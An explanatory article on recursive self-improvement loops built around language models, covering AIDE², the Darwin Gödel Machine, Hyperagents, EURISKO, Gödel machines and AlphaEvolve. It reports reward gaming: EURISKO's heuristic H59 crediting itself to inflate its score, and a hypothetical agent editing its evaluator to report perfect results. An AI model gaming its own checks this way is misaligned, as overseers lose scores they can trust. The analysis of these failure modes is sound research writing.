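# Recursive self-improvement through search over AI-written code and tools: how the loops work and where they stop

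## The loop and the idea of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system changes itself and the changed system then makes the next change. In the last few years, researchers have built small working versions on top of language models. A model proposes an edit to some code, a test scores the result, and the edit stays if the score went up. Sometimes the code is an ordinary program, such as a scheduling routine. Sometimes it is the code that the AI system itself runs on, and these cases have revived an argument from the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. Both the loops and the process in that argument are called recursive self-improvement, and the shared name tends to hide the details that determine how relevant the loops are to the argument.

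### A model and the code around it

Each of these systems is built around a base model, a large language model that has already been trained. It takes in text and produces text. What it learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly the units of the network act on one another. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) compares them to adjustable dials. In most of the loops the weights are frozen, so the model is the same at the end of the experiment as at the start.

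A base model can only write text, so other code has to recognise when that text requests an action, such as opening a file or running a program, then carry it out and add the result to the model's input. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, consists of that code, the standing instructions (the prompt), the tools and any notes saved between sessions. *SIA* (2026) describes a scaffold around the model gpt-oss-120b made up of a prompt placed before every call to the model, Python code that routes the model's requests to the right handler, and code that turns the final reply into an answer a grader can check.

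A model and its scaffold together make an agent, a system that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as M and the scaffold, which it calls the harness, as H, and marks both with the version number of the whole system. Either part can change from one version to the next while the other stays the same. The scaffold consists mostly of ordinary text files, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own scaffold without access to the weights or a training run.

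Measuring whether such an edit helped requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. For coding agents, the tasks are often bugs from real software, and an attempt succeeds if the repaired program passes its tests.

### Propose, test, keep

The basic cycle has few moving parts.

1. A program called the improver, usually an agent itself, reads the current version of the thing to improve, often with records of where that version failed, and writes a changed version. This is the candidate.
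2. The candidate runs on the benchmark tasks.
3. An evaluator (a test suite, a numerical measure, sometimes another model acting as judge) gives it a score.
4. A selection rule keeps the candidate or throws it away. The simplest rule keeps it only if it beats the best version so far. Other systems store weaker versions too, in an archive, since a mediocre candidate can turn out to be a good starting point.
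5. The next round starts from what the rule kept.

When the candidate is itself an agent, there are two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on a task by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. The outer loop changes the agent between rounds of this work.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that nests one loop inside another. Each inner-loop agent gets a codebase, a measure to increase and a fixed budget in dollars, so that it can't score higher simply by spending more. The agent writes one solution after another, sees a public score for each, and chooses one to submit when the money runs out. The outer loop then scores that solution on private data. With T tasks and a private score r for each, the grade of agent a is the average, g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T. Since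 an agent is also code, an outer-loop agent can apply the same procedure to agents, reading the earlier ones and their grades and then writing a new one. In the main run, which took eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

The private data guard against an agent tuning its answer to the score it can see. But the outer loop selects agents by their private grades, so some may be selected because of luck or a quirk of those tasks. Careful experiments therefore test the chosen agent on held-out tasks that played no part in the selection.

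In a hypothetical example of the self-editing version, a coding agent solves 40 of the 100 tasks in its benchmark. It can change a file only by rewriting the whole file, and when the file is two thousand lines long, the model tends to drop or garble something. Set to work on its own scaffold, the agent writes a new tool that replaces one passage and leaves the rest alone. The outer loop runs the new version on the same 100 tasks and keeps it because it solves 46.

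In the next round, the 46-task version does the editing. Suppose it tries to add a step that runs a project's tests before the agent submits an answer. It has to edit its own main file, which is long, and it does so with the tool from the previous round. That tool has now helped with six more benchmark tasks and has also helped build the next version of the agent.

This double use comes from the choice of task, because repairing somebody else's program and altering one's own scaffold are much the same work. An agent that translates contracts could give itself a better glossary and score higher, but it would be no better at rewriting its scaffold. That is one reason so many of the experiments use coding agents. One such agent is Live-SWE-Agent, which, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while it is solving software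 problems.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument behind the larger hopes and fears about recursive self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition, though *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it.

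Good's premises don't fully support "unquestionably." They establish that one machine would be better than its makers at design and that it could design one better machine. An explosion requires each new machine to be a better designer than the last, without the gains shrinking or taking longer and longer to find until improvement stops. Good's definition ensures that the first machine is better than people at design, since it beats them at everything, but doesn't specify how much better each successor would be.

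The propose-test-keep loop would supply the repeated step in the middle of Good's argument, in which a machine does the design work and its product then takes over the designing. The loop can start with an agent that fails most of its tasks, which is far below Good's starting point. But it has to find a superior designer by trial, whereas Good assumed one by definition.

Two later writers made the idea more precise in ways that still shape the field. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky defined self-improvement as recursive only when it increases the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its own code once it has formally proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Today's loops replace the proof with a test and keep a candidate because it scored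 higher. A higher score is much easier to establish than a proof, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting the next task or rewrite to go better.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, challenges current forecasts of an explosion by asking what the "self" is. Good's argument did not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads his 1965 argument as one about feedback in technological development, in which the thing that improves could be a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has a more demanding definition of recursive self-improvement, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, but says "We are not there yet." In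 a scaffold loop, the successor is the same base model with different code around it, so the self that improves is the code. It is reasonable to doubt whether changes to that code could ever add up to what Good had in mind.

### Three conditions that come apart

Descriptions of these systems often fail to distinguish three properties: a change persists, the changed system makes the next change, and the changed system makes better changes.

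Persistence is easy to achieve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) arranges methods by how long their effects last. When a model criticises and revises its own answer, the benefit ends with the task. If it adjusts its weights while in use, the adjustment may last for a session. Changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely, because keeping them only requires saving a file, though a saved change may be useless or harmful later.

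Self-application, where the changed system makes the next change, is harder to spot from outside, because an agent that is edited every round looks much like one that does the editing. In AIDE², each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, and Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. But throughout the main run, the editor in the outer loop was a different agent that Weco's engineers had built by hand, and it ran on another base model. In a separate test, the team made one of the improved agents the editor. It kept producing accepted improvements, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to show whether it was a better editor than the hand-built agent.

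Other researchers would not call the main run recursive self-improvement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robotics work, counts a loop as recursive only when the change reaches the improvement process, and few of the systems it covers meet that criterion. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly finds that in the systems it reviews, the part that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, does qualify as recursive, because its agents modify themselves to produce offspring. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) includes a fixed-improver control, in which the original agent makes every change, and that run could not keep improving.

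This result supports the view that the later agents were better improvers, but it doesn't prove it, because by the later rounds the two improvers were working on different agents. A cleaner comparison starts both from the same agent. In the invented example, the old 40-task version and the 46-task version would each edit a copy of the 46-task agent's code, with equal budgets. If both produce a successor that solves 51 tasks, the new file-editing tool has made no difference to the agent as an improver. If the old version's successor solves only 48, the tool has made the agent a better improver. The process is compounding when each improved system is also a better improver than the one before. "Better" has to include faster and cheaper, since an improver that finds the same changes in half the time also speeds up the process.

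Studies rarely compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting points and with equal budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, four had made this comparison.

Compounding matters because, without it, an agent that improves itself gains no faster than one improved by an equally good outsider. If the invented agent gains six tasks in its first round but the changes don't persist, it is back at 40 the next time anyone starts it. If the changes persist and an outside improver that never changes adds six tasks each round, the scores run 40, 46, 52, 58. They are the same if the agent takes over the editing but is no better at it than the outsider was. The loop itself speeds up progress only if the gain in one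 round raises the gain in the next, say from six to seven to nine. Scores can also speed up for other reasons, such as a doubled budget or a run of easy fixes. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the score can't rise past 100 even if the agent keeps improving.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if a process good at developing other processes is turned on itself, we should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", in the words of a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, and that anything resembling human-scale progress is very unlikely. The intuition is that steady progress needs each gain to be almost exactly as large as the last. Suppose the first gain is 6. If each gain is 20% larger than the one before, the eleventh is about 37. If each is 20% smaller, the total of all the gains approaches 30.

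A better improver does not guarantee growing gains, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than the improver's ability. Liu and colleagues report an example from a system called MetaRSI-v1. With the same starting point and matched budgets, a revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round of changes, while the unrevised one gained 4.9. The totals over five rounds were 26.2 and 20.7 points, but the gain per round kept falling in both cases.

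## Searching within a fixed design and searching over the search itself

If a loop can't change its improver, the improver is as good in round fifty as it was in round one. The loop can still produce better and better programs, but its gains can't compound. An assessment of any of these systems should therefore start with which parts the loop is allowed to change.

### What the loop may edit

In the most modest version, the loop edits a program that plays no part in the editing. For example, an agent rewrites a scheduling routine and keeps whichever version wastes the least machine time. The routine may end up better than anything a person would have written, but the agent is unchanged when it starts its next job.

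A separate, unchanging improver can also repair a program that is itself an agent, as in ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems). Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ADAS in *Hyperagents* as a comparison for their own system. In the rebuilt version, only the original agent writes new agents.

If the agent that receives an edit also makes the next one, a better file-editing tool helps it both solve tasks and improve its own code, as it did for the invented agent that went from 40 solved tasks to 46. But the agent may still be following a routine that it can't change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model follows a fixed prompt from the designers to study a failed task and pick one improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The agent can rewrite its tools but not the prompt used to choose what to work on. If a loop can also edit this prompt, the agent's notes on earlier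 attempts, and its method for analyzing failures, it can change the procedure that generates edits.

That leaves the rules for judging the results: which earlier versions may be used to produce new ones, which tasks count, and how the evaluator scores an attempt.

A loop at any of these levels could retrain its model or leave the weights unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes weight updates as slower and more stable, and scaffold edits as faster and easier to reverse. A large change to the system is not evidence that the improver has changed, because a training run can alter every weight in a model while the learning algorithm stays the same.

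The table shows what some of the main systems edit and what they leave fixed. EURISKO, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat conceived at Stanford in 1976, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine predate language models. None of the other systems in the table changes its model's weights.

| System | What the loop edits | What makes the edits | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the starting agent of AIDE², at work on one task | A program for that task | AIDE₀ | The agent, its search rule, the score, the model |
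| ADAS, as rebuilt for *Hyperagents* | Other agents | The original agent | The improver, the selection rule, the evaluator, the model |
| AIDE², main run | A research agent, including its search rule and memory | A hand-built agent | The hand-built agent, the outer selection rule, the tasks and grades, the budgets, both models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | The agent that is being edited | The prompt that chooses improvements, the selection rule, the evaluator, the model |
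| Hyperagents, main experiments | An agent's task code and its procedure for generating changes | The agent that is being edited | The selection rule, the evaluator, the tasks, the number of rounds, the model |
| Hyperagents, side experiment | The same, plus the rule for choosing parents | The agent that is being edited | The evaluator, the tasks, the number of rounds, the model |
| EURISKO | Concepts, heuristics and, with poor results, its control code | Its heuristics | A small protected core, added after one rule exploited the scoring; Lenat's own reviews |
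| Gödel machine (theoretical) | All of its software | Any program with a proof of benefit | The hardware, and the goal and axioms in force during the proof |

Whether a row counts as self-modification depends partly on what the "self" includes. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, points out that a network, the network plus its training algorithm, and the whole pipeline around them are three different systems. Including more in the "self" changes which system is being discussed but gives the original network no new ability. This partly explains the disagreement over AIDE². The two-loop system as a whole changes part of itself, but another agent edits the research agent inside it.

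### The same equation, one level up

The notation that Srikanth and colleagues use for AIDE² makes the fixed parts easy to find. In the inner loop, an agent a writes candidate number i after seeing the earlier candidates and their public scores:

xᵢ = a(x_earlier, scores)

One level up, agents and their grades take the place of programs and their scores, and the outer-loop agent, a_out, writes agent number k:

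a_k = a_out(a_earlier, grades)

The selection rule keeps whichever agent has the highest grade, g(a), so far.

In the inner equation, the agent a is on the right of the equals sign. It does the searching, and nothing in that equation changes how it searches. AIDE₀ can draft a new solution, debug a broken one or improve a working one, and it always builds on the solution with the highest score. This rule is questionable because that solution may not lead to better ones, but AIDE₀ can't change the rule, however many programs it writes. In the outer equation, the agent is on the left, and the outer loop can edit its rules. During the main run, the outer loop rewrote the rule for choosing which solution to build on several times.

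But a_out is now on the right, and it has no subscript. It is the same agent in round 1 and round 99. For the agents to do their own editing, the latest accepted agent has to take that place:

a_k = a_best so far(a_earlier, grades)

The improver now changes from round to round, but the grading function g and the rule that picks the highest grade are still fixed.

### The regress argument

Zhang and colleagues start from the problem that a fixed improver can only improve another system within the limits of its own design. One could add a second improver to work on the first, but then the second is fixed and its design sets the limits. Adding more levels doesn't solve the problem, because the improver at the top is always fixed.

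The argument does show that a finite stack of improvers always has a fixed one at the top, but it is less clear how much that matters. A fixed improver that can write any Python file can in principle write any agent. Its design affects how many attempts it needs to find a good one, and with only a few dozen or a few hundred attempts, it may run out before it does. The regress is best read as an argument about speed, as it is in the summary of *Hyperagents*.

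The proposed alternative to stacking editors is a hyperagent, a single program that contains both the code for doing tasks and the code for making changes. It can rewrite either part, so it doesn't need another editor above it.

This deals with the regress of improvers, but part of the system stays fixed. An appendix lists what a hyperagent can't edit: the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of rounds and, outside one side experiment, the rule for choosing parents. The stated reasons are safety, comparable runs and the risk that the system would game its own evaluation. The appendix acknowledges that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary," and the claim for hyperagents is that they move the boundary a long way out.

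Moving the boundary out past the evaluator as well would let the search change how it is scored. If the invented coding agent could edit the file that counts its passed tests, one possible edit would make the file report 100 every time. The selection rule would keep that edit, since nothing scores higher, and from then on the scores would no longer distinguish good changes from bad ones. The agent doesn't have to be devious for this to happen, because a search that keeps whatever raises the score will keep this edit if it ever comes up. Changing one number is also much easier than learning to repair 54 more programs.

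Good-faith edits to the evaluator also make versions of the agent hard to compare. If the agent replaces twenty stale tasks with harder ones and then solves 44, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it is better or worse than the version that solved 46 of the old set. A person or program also has to decide whether the new test is better than the old one, and needs a standard for that decision.

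Koch calls this the evaluative lock. Suppose a system replaces its criterion for judging changes. If the new criterion was accepted under the old one, its authority still comes from the old one. If it was accepted under some other criterion, that was the one actually in use and should be stated. Koch's conclusion is weaker than the regress argument's. A criterion must stay fixed only while it is in use, and it can be revised later. An evaluator could therefore change over time, with each version passing the test set by the one before. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of an artificial system that does this today. The standards could also drift, since each version may pass the previous version's test even if the tenth would fail the first test.

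When a program can edit all of itself, the fixed part is therefore the evaluator. This is still a real gain, because the improver can now get better, whereas a fixed improver would slow the search. But the evaluator still determines what counts as better, and it stops providing useful guidance once the system has learned to satisfy it.

### EURISKO

EURISKO ran for a time with an evaluator that its own rules could access. Its predecessor, AM, explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown name this as AM's apparent ultimate limitation, because it kept opening up fields for which it had no specific guidance. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too.

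Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) stored each heuristic rule as a record with labelled fields, or slots, in the same format as its records for prime numbers or laser guns. The slots held the rule's conditions, its actions and a score called Worth, which ran up to about 1,000. Because rules were records, a rule that modified records could also modify rules, so Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules.

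One of EURISKO's heuristics was to generalise anything with a good record. A heuristic labelled H12 had a good record, so EURISKO tried changing the "and" in its conditions to "or." The new rule's conditions were met much more often than H12's, but the rule was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it, wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and eventually kept two of them. One banned changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's conditions. EURISKO had changed its own procedure for generating changes in response to a failure, about four decades before anyone tried this with a language model.

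Lenat found that testing a rule took roughly ten times the effort of testing a concept, because a rule might have to produce a dozen concepts before anyone could tell whether it was any good. Effort multiplies in the same way in AIDE², where grading an agent once requires running it on the entire set of tasks.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game. Players of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron* design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget, under rules that fill a hundred pages or more. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, and EURISKO designed fleets, pitted them against one another in simulation and drew design rules from the outcomes. This took 1,300 hours of computer time. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. It won the national tournament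 in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won again in 1982. The second win came partly from a general rule the program had formed the year before, which was to choose designs that are nearly, but not quite, extreme.

Lenat credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. Each morning he went through the night's output, threw out rules that seemed wrong and rewarded the ones that seemed good. He also acknowledged that many of the winning ideas were loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit then left 100 and did no harm. This is good tournament play but would be useless to a navy, and nothing in the program's score could have distinguished loopholes from ideas that would work in a real fleet.

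Results elsewhere were mixed. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report some novel designs and design rules for three-dimensional electronic devices in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 concepts that both the program and human reviewers rated interesting. Eleven of them were valuable new heuristics, but EURISKO produced no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

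H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, and its Worth, which was supposed to measure a rule's usefulness, quickly climbed to 999. Lenat's group was excited but couldn't see what made the rule so good. When they watched it closely, they found that after another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its Worth even though it had done nothing useful.

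This kind of trick was hard to block because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard added to it. The group finally set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. Zhang and colleagues put a similar limit on what hyperagents can modify, partly for the same reason.

In his 1983 paper, Lenat attributed EURISKO's limits to how the program proposed changes, not to H59. AM had worked by making small alterations to short pieces of Lisp code. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so altering one useful idea often produced another. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same alterations stopped producing much of use. Heuristics were harder to alter this way from the start, because some had conditions or actions more than a page long, and a small random change to a page of code usually breaks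 it.

Lenat's fix was to split the heuristics into many specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The success rate recovered, but the set of slots then had to keep growing, by about one new kind for every seven heuristics, or the program would eventually bog down again. The fix also didn't extend to EURISKO's main control loop. Lenat had made the loop editable so that the program could improve it, but he reports that the attempts "always resulted in bugs." According to a history of the program on the forum LessWrong, people also had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every new subject, which led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

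Language models remove much of the obstacle that Lenat described. A model can read code and change it with some regard for what it does, which is a large part of why loops that edit whole scaffolds are now practical. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* makes a similar case. It also repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO relied heavily on its user as the evaluator and had no reliable way of its own to work out which rules deserved credit. Lenat's morning reviews support this criticism. Better proposals don't help with that problem and may make it worse, since a model that is good at finding useful edits is probably also good at finding ones like H59.

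### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's own design gives the evaluator's job to mathematics. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that starts with some ordinary program p for dealing with its environment. Part of p is a proof searcher. The searcher works with a set of axioms, statements that it takes as given, and these describe:

- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
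- the initial program, including the proof searcher itself
- whatever is known about the environment, which may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions
- the goal, as a utility function that also counts the cost of computation

A typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step t to the end of the machine's life at step T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

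The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite p and an attempted proof about that program. It is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement:

u(if the rewrite runs now) > u(if p stays as it is)

When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace anything in p. Until then it carries on as before.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite adopted in this way is "globally optimal." A machine that keeps p also keeps its proof searcher, which might find a better rewrite later, and the right-hand side already includes the value of that chance. So a proof that rewriting now is worth more than keeping p also proves that rewriting now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. An ordinary hill-climbing search takes any step that leads upward and can end at a local maximum, whereas the Gödel machine takes a step only after proving that it is better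 than waiting. Schmidhuber's later survey *2006* (2007) notes that the result covers even rewrites that destroy the proof searcher, so the machine may stop improving itself if it has proved that doing so is worth more than keeping p.

"Globally optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The theorem applies to each rewrite the machine adopts, but doesn't guarantee that it will adopt any. If the machine never finds a proof, it will run its first program forever, however bad it is, without violating the theorem. The optimality is also relative to the axioms, the available time and memory, and the initial proof-search strategy.

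A theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, for whom the machine is named, limits what it can do. Any consistent formal system of the kind it uses that is strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that the system can't prove. Some of those could be statements that a certain rewrite is beneficial, and the machine has to skip such rewrites even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it would never prove any rewrite useful. He dismisses the concern because, if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. That seems too quick, since engineers often adopt changes that worked when tried, without proof that they will help.

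The time needed to find proofs is likely to become a limit much sooner. Checking all possible proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof needed. Schmidhuber's searcher does better by testing short programs that generate proofs, which lets it find some long but regular proofs quickly. It is optimal in terms of O() notation, meaning that no other method is faster by more than a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. A Gödel machine could in principle reduce it by rewriting its own searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to prove that the rewrite helps. Zhang and colleagues describe the approach as impractical in real-world settings.

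To prove that adding the invented agent's file-editing tool raises expected utility, the searcher would have to show that a language model with billions of weights does better with the tool than without it across the bugs it will meet. The axioms could describe the arithmetic inside the model exactly, but nobody has axioms for the bugs that programmers will report next month. A person could be fairly confident in the tool after looking at it for a minute, and more confident after running it on a hundred tasks, without being any closer to a proof.

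### What a test gives up

Today's loops run the hundred tasks instead, and so give up several things that a proof would have provided.

The most obvious loss is certainty about the comparison. Suppose the new version of the agent solved 10 tasks that the old one had failed, and failed 4 that the old one had solved, for a total of 46 against 40. Models answer somewhat differently from one run to the next, so some tasks will flip even if the edit did nothing. If each of the 14 flips was equally likely to go either way, the new version would come out at least this far ahead about 9% of the time. The risk of keeping a worthless edit grows with the number of edits the outer loop tries. If it tries 20 worthless edits, each with 14 such flips against a fresh run of the old version, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will look this good and the loop will keep it.

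More repetitions can shrink that kind of error, but they can't extend the result to tasks that weren't in the test. A Gödel machine's proof, by contrast, covers the machine's whole future, as far as the axioms describe it. Predicting performance on next month's bugs from a benchmark score is induction, and its reliability depends on how closely those bugs resemble the old ones.

Tests also don't compare taking a step now with waiting for a better one. The simplest selection rule ignores whether a step will make a better one harder to reach later, so the search can get stuck at a local optimum. Keeping an archive of versions helps only partly, because a better route may not start from any of them.

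For recursion, the most important loss in moving from proof to testing is that errors accumulate over a series of changes. If the axioms are true, a hundred proved rewrites are as safe as one, because each proof already accounts for what the rewritten machine will do later. With testing, suppose each accepted edit has a 90% chance of being a real improvement, independently of the rest. The chance that ten in a row are all real improvements is about 35%. When the agent edits itself, a bad edit that passes the test also affects how the agent writes and chooses later edits. For example, an edit that makes the agent worse at interpreting its own failures will make its later proposals worse, and the benchmark may not reveal the problem for several rounds.

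One response is to keep every change provisional. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the success-story algorithm, a method from Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s that undoes self-modifications so that those remaining are associated with a long-term acceleration of reward. Changes don't have to be proven good in advance, because mistakes can be reversed once they are noticed. This suits a scaffold, where undoing a change means restoring an old file, but it still depends on a reward signal that reliably reveals mistakes.

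Requiring proof wouldn't remove that dependence either. A valid proof shows only that a rewrite serves the utility function in the axioms, which may not describe what anyone wanted. If Lenat had given a Gödel machine the goal of being listed as the discoverer of as many good conjectures as possible, it would have adopted H59's trick as soon as it could prove that doing so would increase its utility.

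## Searching for better programs with a fixed procedure

Lenat's small changes yielded little once the code grew long. Genetic programming, an older tradition of evolving programs by mutation and selection, had a related problem because people wrote its mutation rules by hand. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues point out in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that such rules are hard to design and can miss what matters in a particular field.

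A base model can replace those rules because it can read the code it changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this in biological terms, with the model supplying the variation and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. The search can still work when most suggestions are bad, because the evaluator discards the bad ones and only the time spent writing and testing them is lost.

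Most searches of this kind never change their own procedure, but they have still produced code that Google runs every day.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced its system AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user provides a working program, which can be crude, and marks the blocks of code that may change. The user also writes the evaluator, which can return more than one score.

AlphaEvolve starts each cycle by picking one program from the archive as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores and the user's instructions, sometimes adding equations or a research paper. In an example from the white paper, the program trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version, whose classifier was 79.6% accurate, the parent, whose classifier was 86.2% accurate, and a request for a new idea.

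The model outputs a short explanation and a set of edits. In the example, the explanation is that the network is too small, and the edits double the number of main building blocks from three to six and switch to an optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights during training) that discourages large weights. Each edit contains a passage to find and its replacement, so the rest of the file stays unchanged. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator trains and scores the resulting candidate. Promising candidates go into the archive with their results.

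Testing one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing. AlphaEvolve therefore starts with tests that need little computing and runs the more demanding ones only on candidates that pass. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly wrote large numbers of suggested edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote occasional better ones.

One part of AlphaEvolve's procedure changes during a run. The model also suggests instructions for its own prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate archive. When the team switched this off in a test on matrix multiplication, the results got worse. People choose the evaluator, the models and the rules for selecting parent programs, which all stay fixed during the run. Getting these choices right can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that best guided AlphaEvolve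 towards valid solutions.

### One file, a tree or a population

Searches over programs differ greatly in what they store, and the simplest store a single program. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent edits one file, which contains a small language model and its training code. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, then measures the average number of bits it uses to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. If the number falls, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour.

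This rule can lose good ideas that need two changes to work. Suppose a new optimiser would beat the old one, but only with a smaller step size. The agent tries the optimiser alone, gets a worse score and discards it. It might later make both changes at once, or return to the idea after reading its log, but the rule doesn't keep the worse-scoring program as a starting point.

AIDE, the ancestor of the research agents in AIDE², remembers every attempt. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, store them as a tree T, in which each node is a script with its score and each branch is an edit. A step has two parts:

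s = π(T)

s_new = f(s, Σ(T))

The search rule π picks the script s to work on. The model, f, then edits it using Σ(T), a short summary of earlier attempts and their scores. The summary keeps the prompt from growing with every attempt. As in AIDE₀, π chooses between drafting, debugging and improving. AIDE writes several different drafts first, limits its debugging attempts, and changes one thing at a time when improving a script, so that each change's effect can be measured.

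The tree helps less than one might expect because π usually returns to the best script. AIDE would record the script with the new optimiser and then most likely go back to the old script. AIDE gets more of its variety from the separate drafts at the start.

The design still made a large difference on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions that OpenAI assembled from the site Kaggle. With GPT-4o, AIDE won a medal in 8.7% of competitions, roughly double the 4.4% for OpenHands, a more general agent using the same model. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview roughly doubled AIDE's rate again, to 16.9%.

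AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, keep a population of programs. AlphaEvolve's archive borrows from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and from another older method, which divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. The weaker script with the new optimiser can survive in such a population if it differs enough from the leader, and a later edit may then reduce its step size.

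FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, needed tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any language and needs only thousands of samples. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve does better with stronger ones. This difference matters for recursion because a search that helps build a better model benefits only if that model improves its results.

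Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, compared a population with a single file directly. They kept autoresearch's task and five-minute runs, used Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, and replaced the keep-or-discard rule with a small population whose members could also borrow ideas from one another. Over 100 experiments, the original loop soon levelled off, while all three population versions kept improving and finished ahead. (One of the three could also edit its own search rules.)

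A population can still fill up with many versions of one idea. Luo, Huang and colleagues argue in *SEAEVO* (2026) that you can't detect this from code and scores alone, because two programs can look quite different and use the same strategy. They attached a written description of the strategy to each program and grouped the archive by those descriptions, which improved existing population systems in most of their tests. The search settings can also be wrong for a problem. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, failed to converge on a circle-packing problem unless a person stopped it after 100 rounds and restarted it with different settings.

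### What AlphaEvolve improved at Google

One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, so careless assignments strand capacity. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine the score

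−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines where the job would use both resources evenly. If a job would take 20% of each on one machine, that machine scores −2.4. A machine where it would take 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that had played no part in the search and then deployed it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

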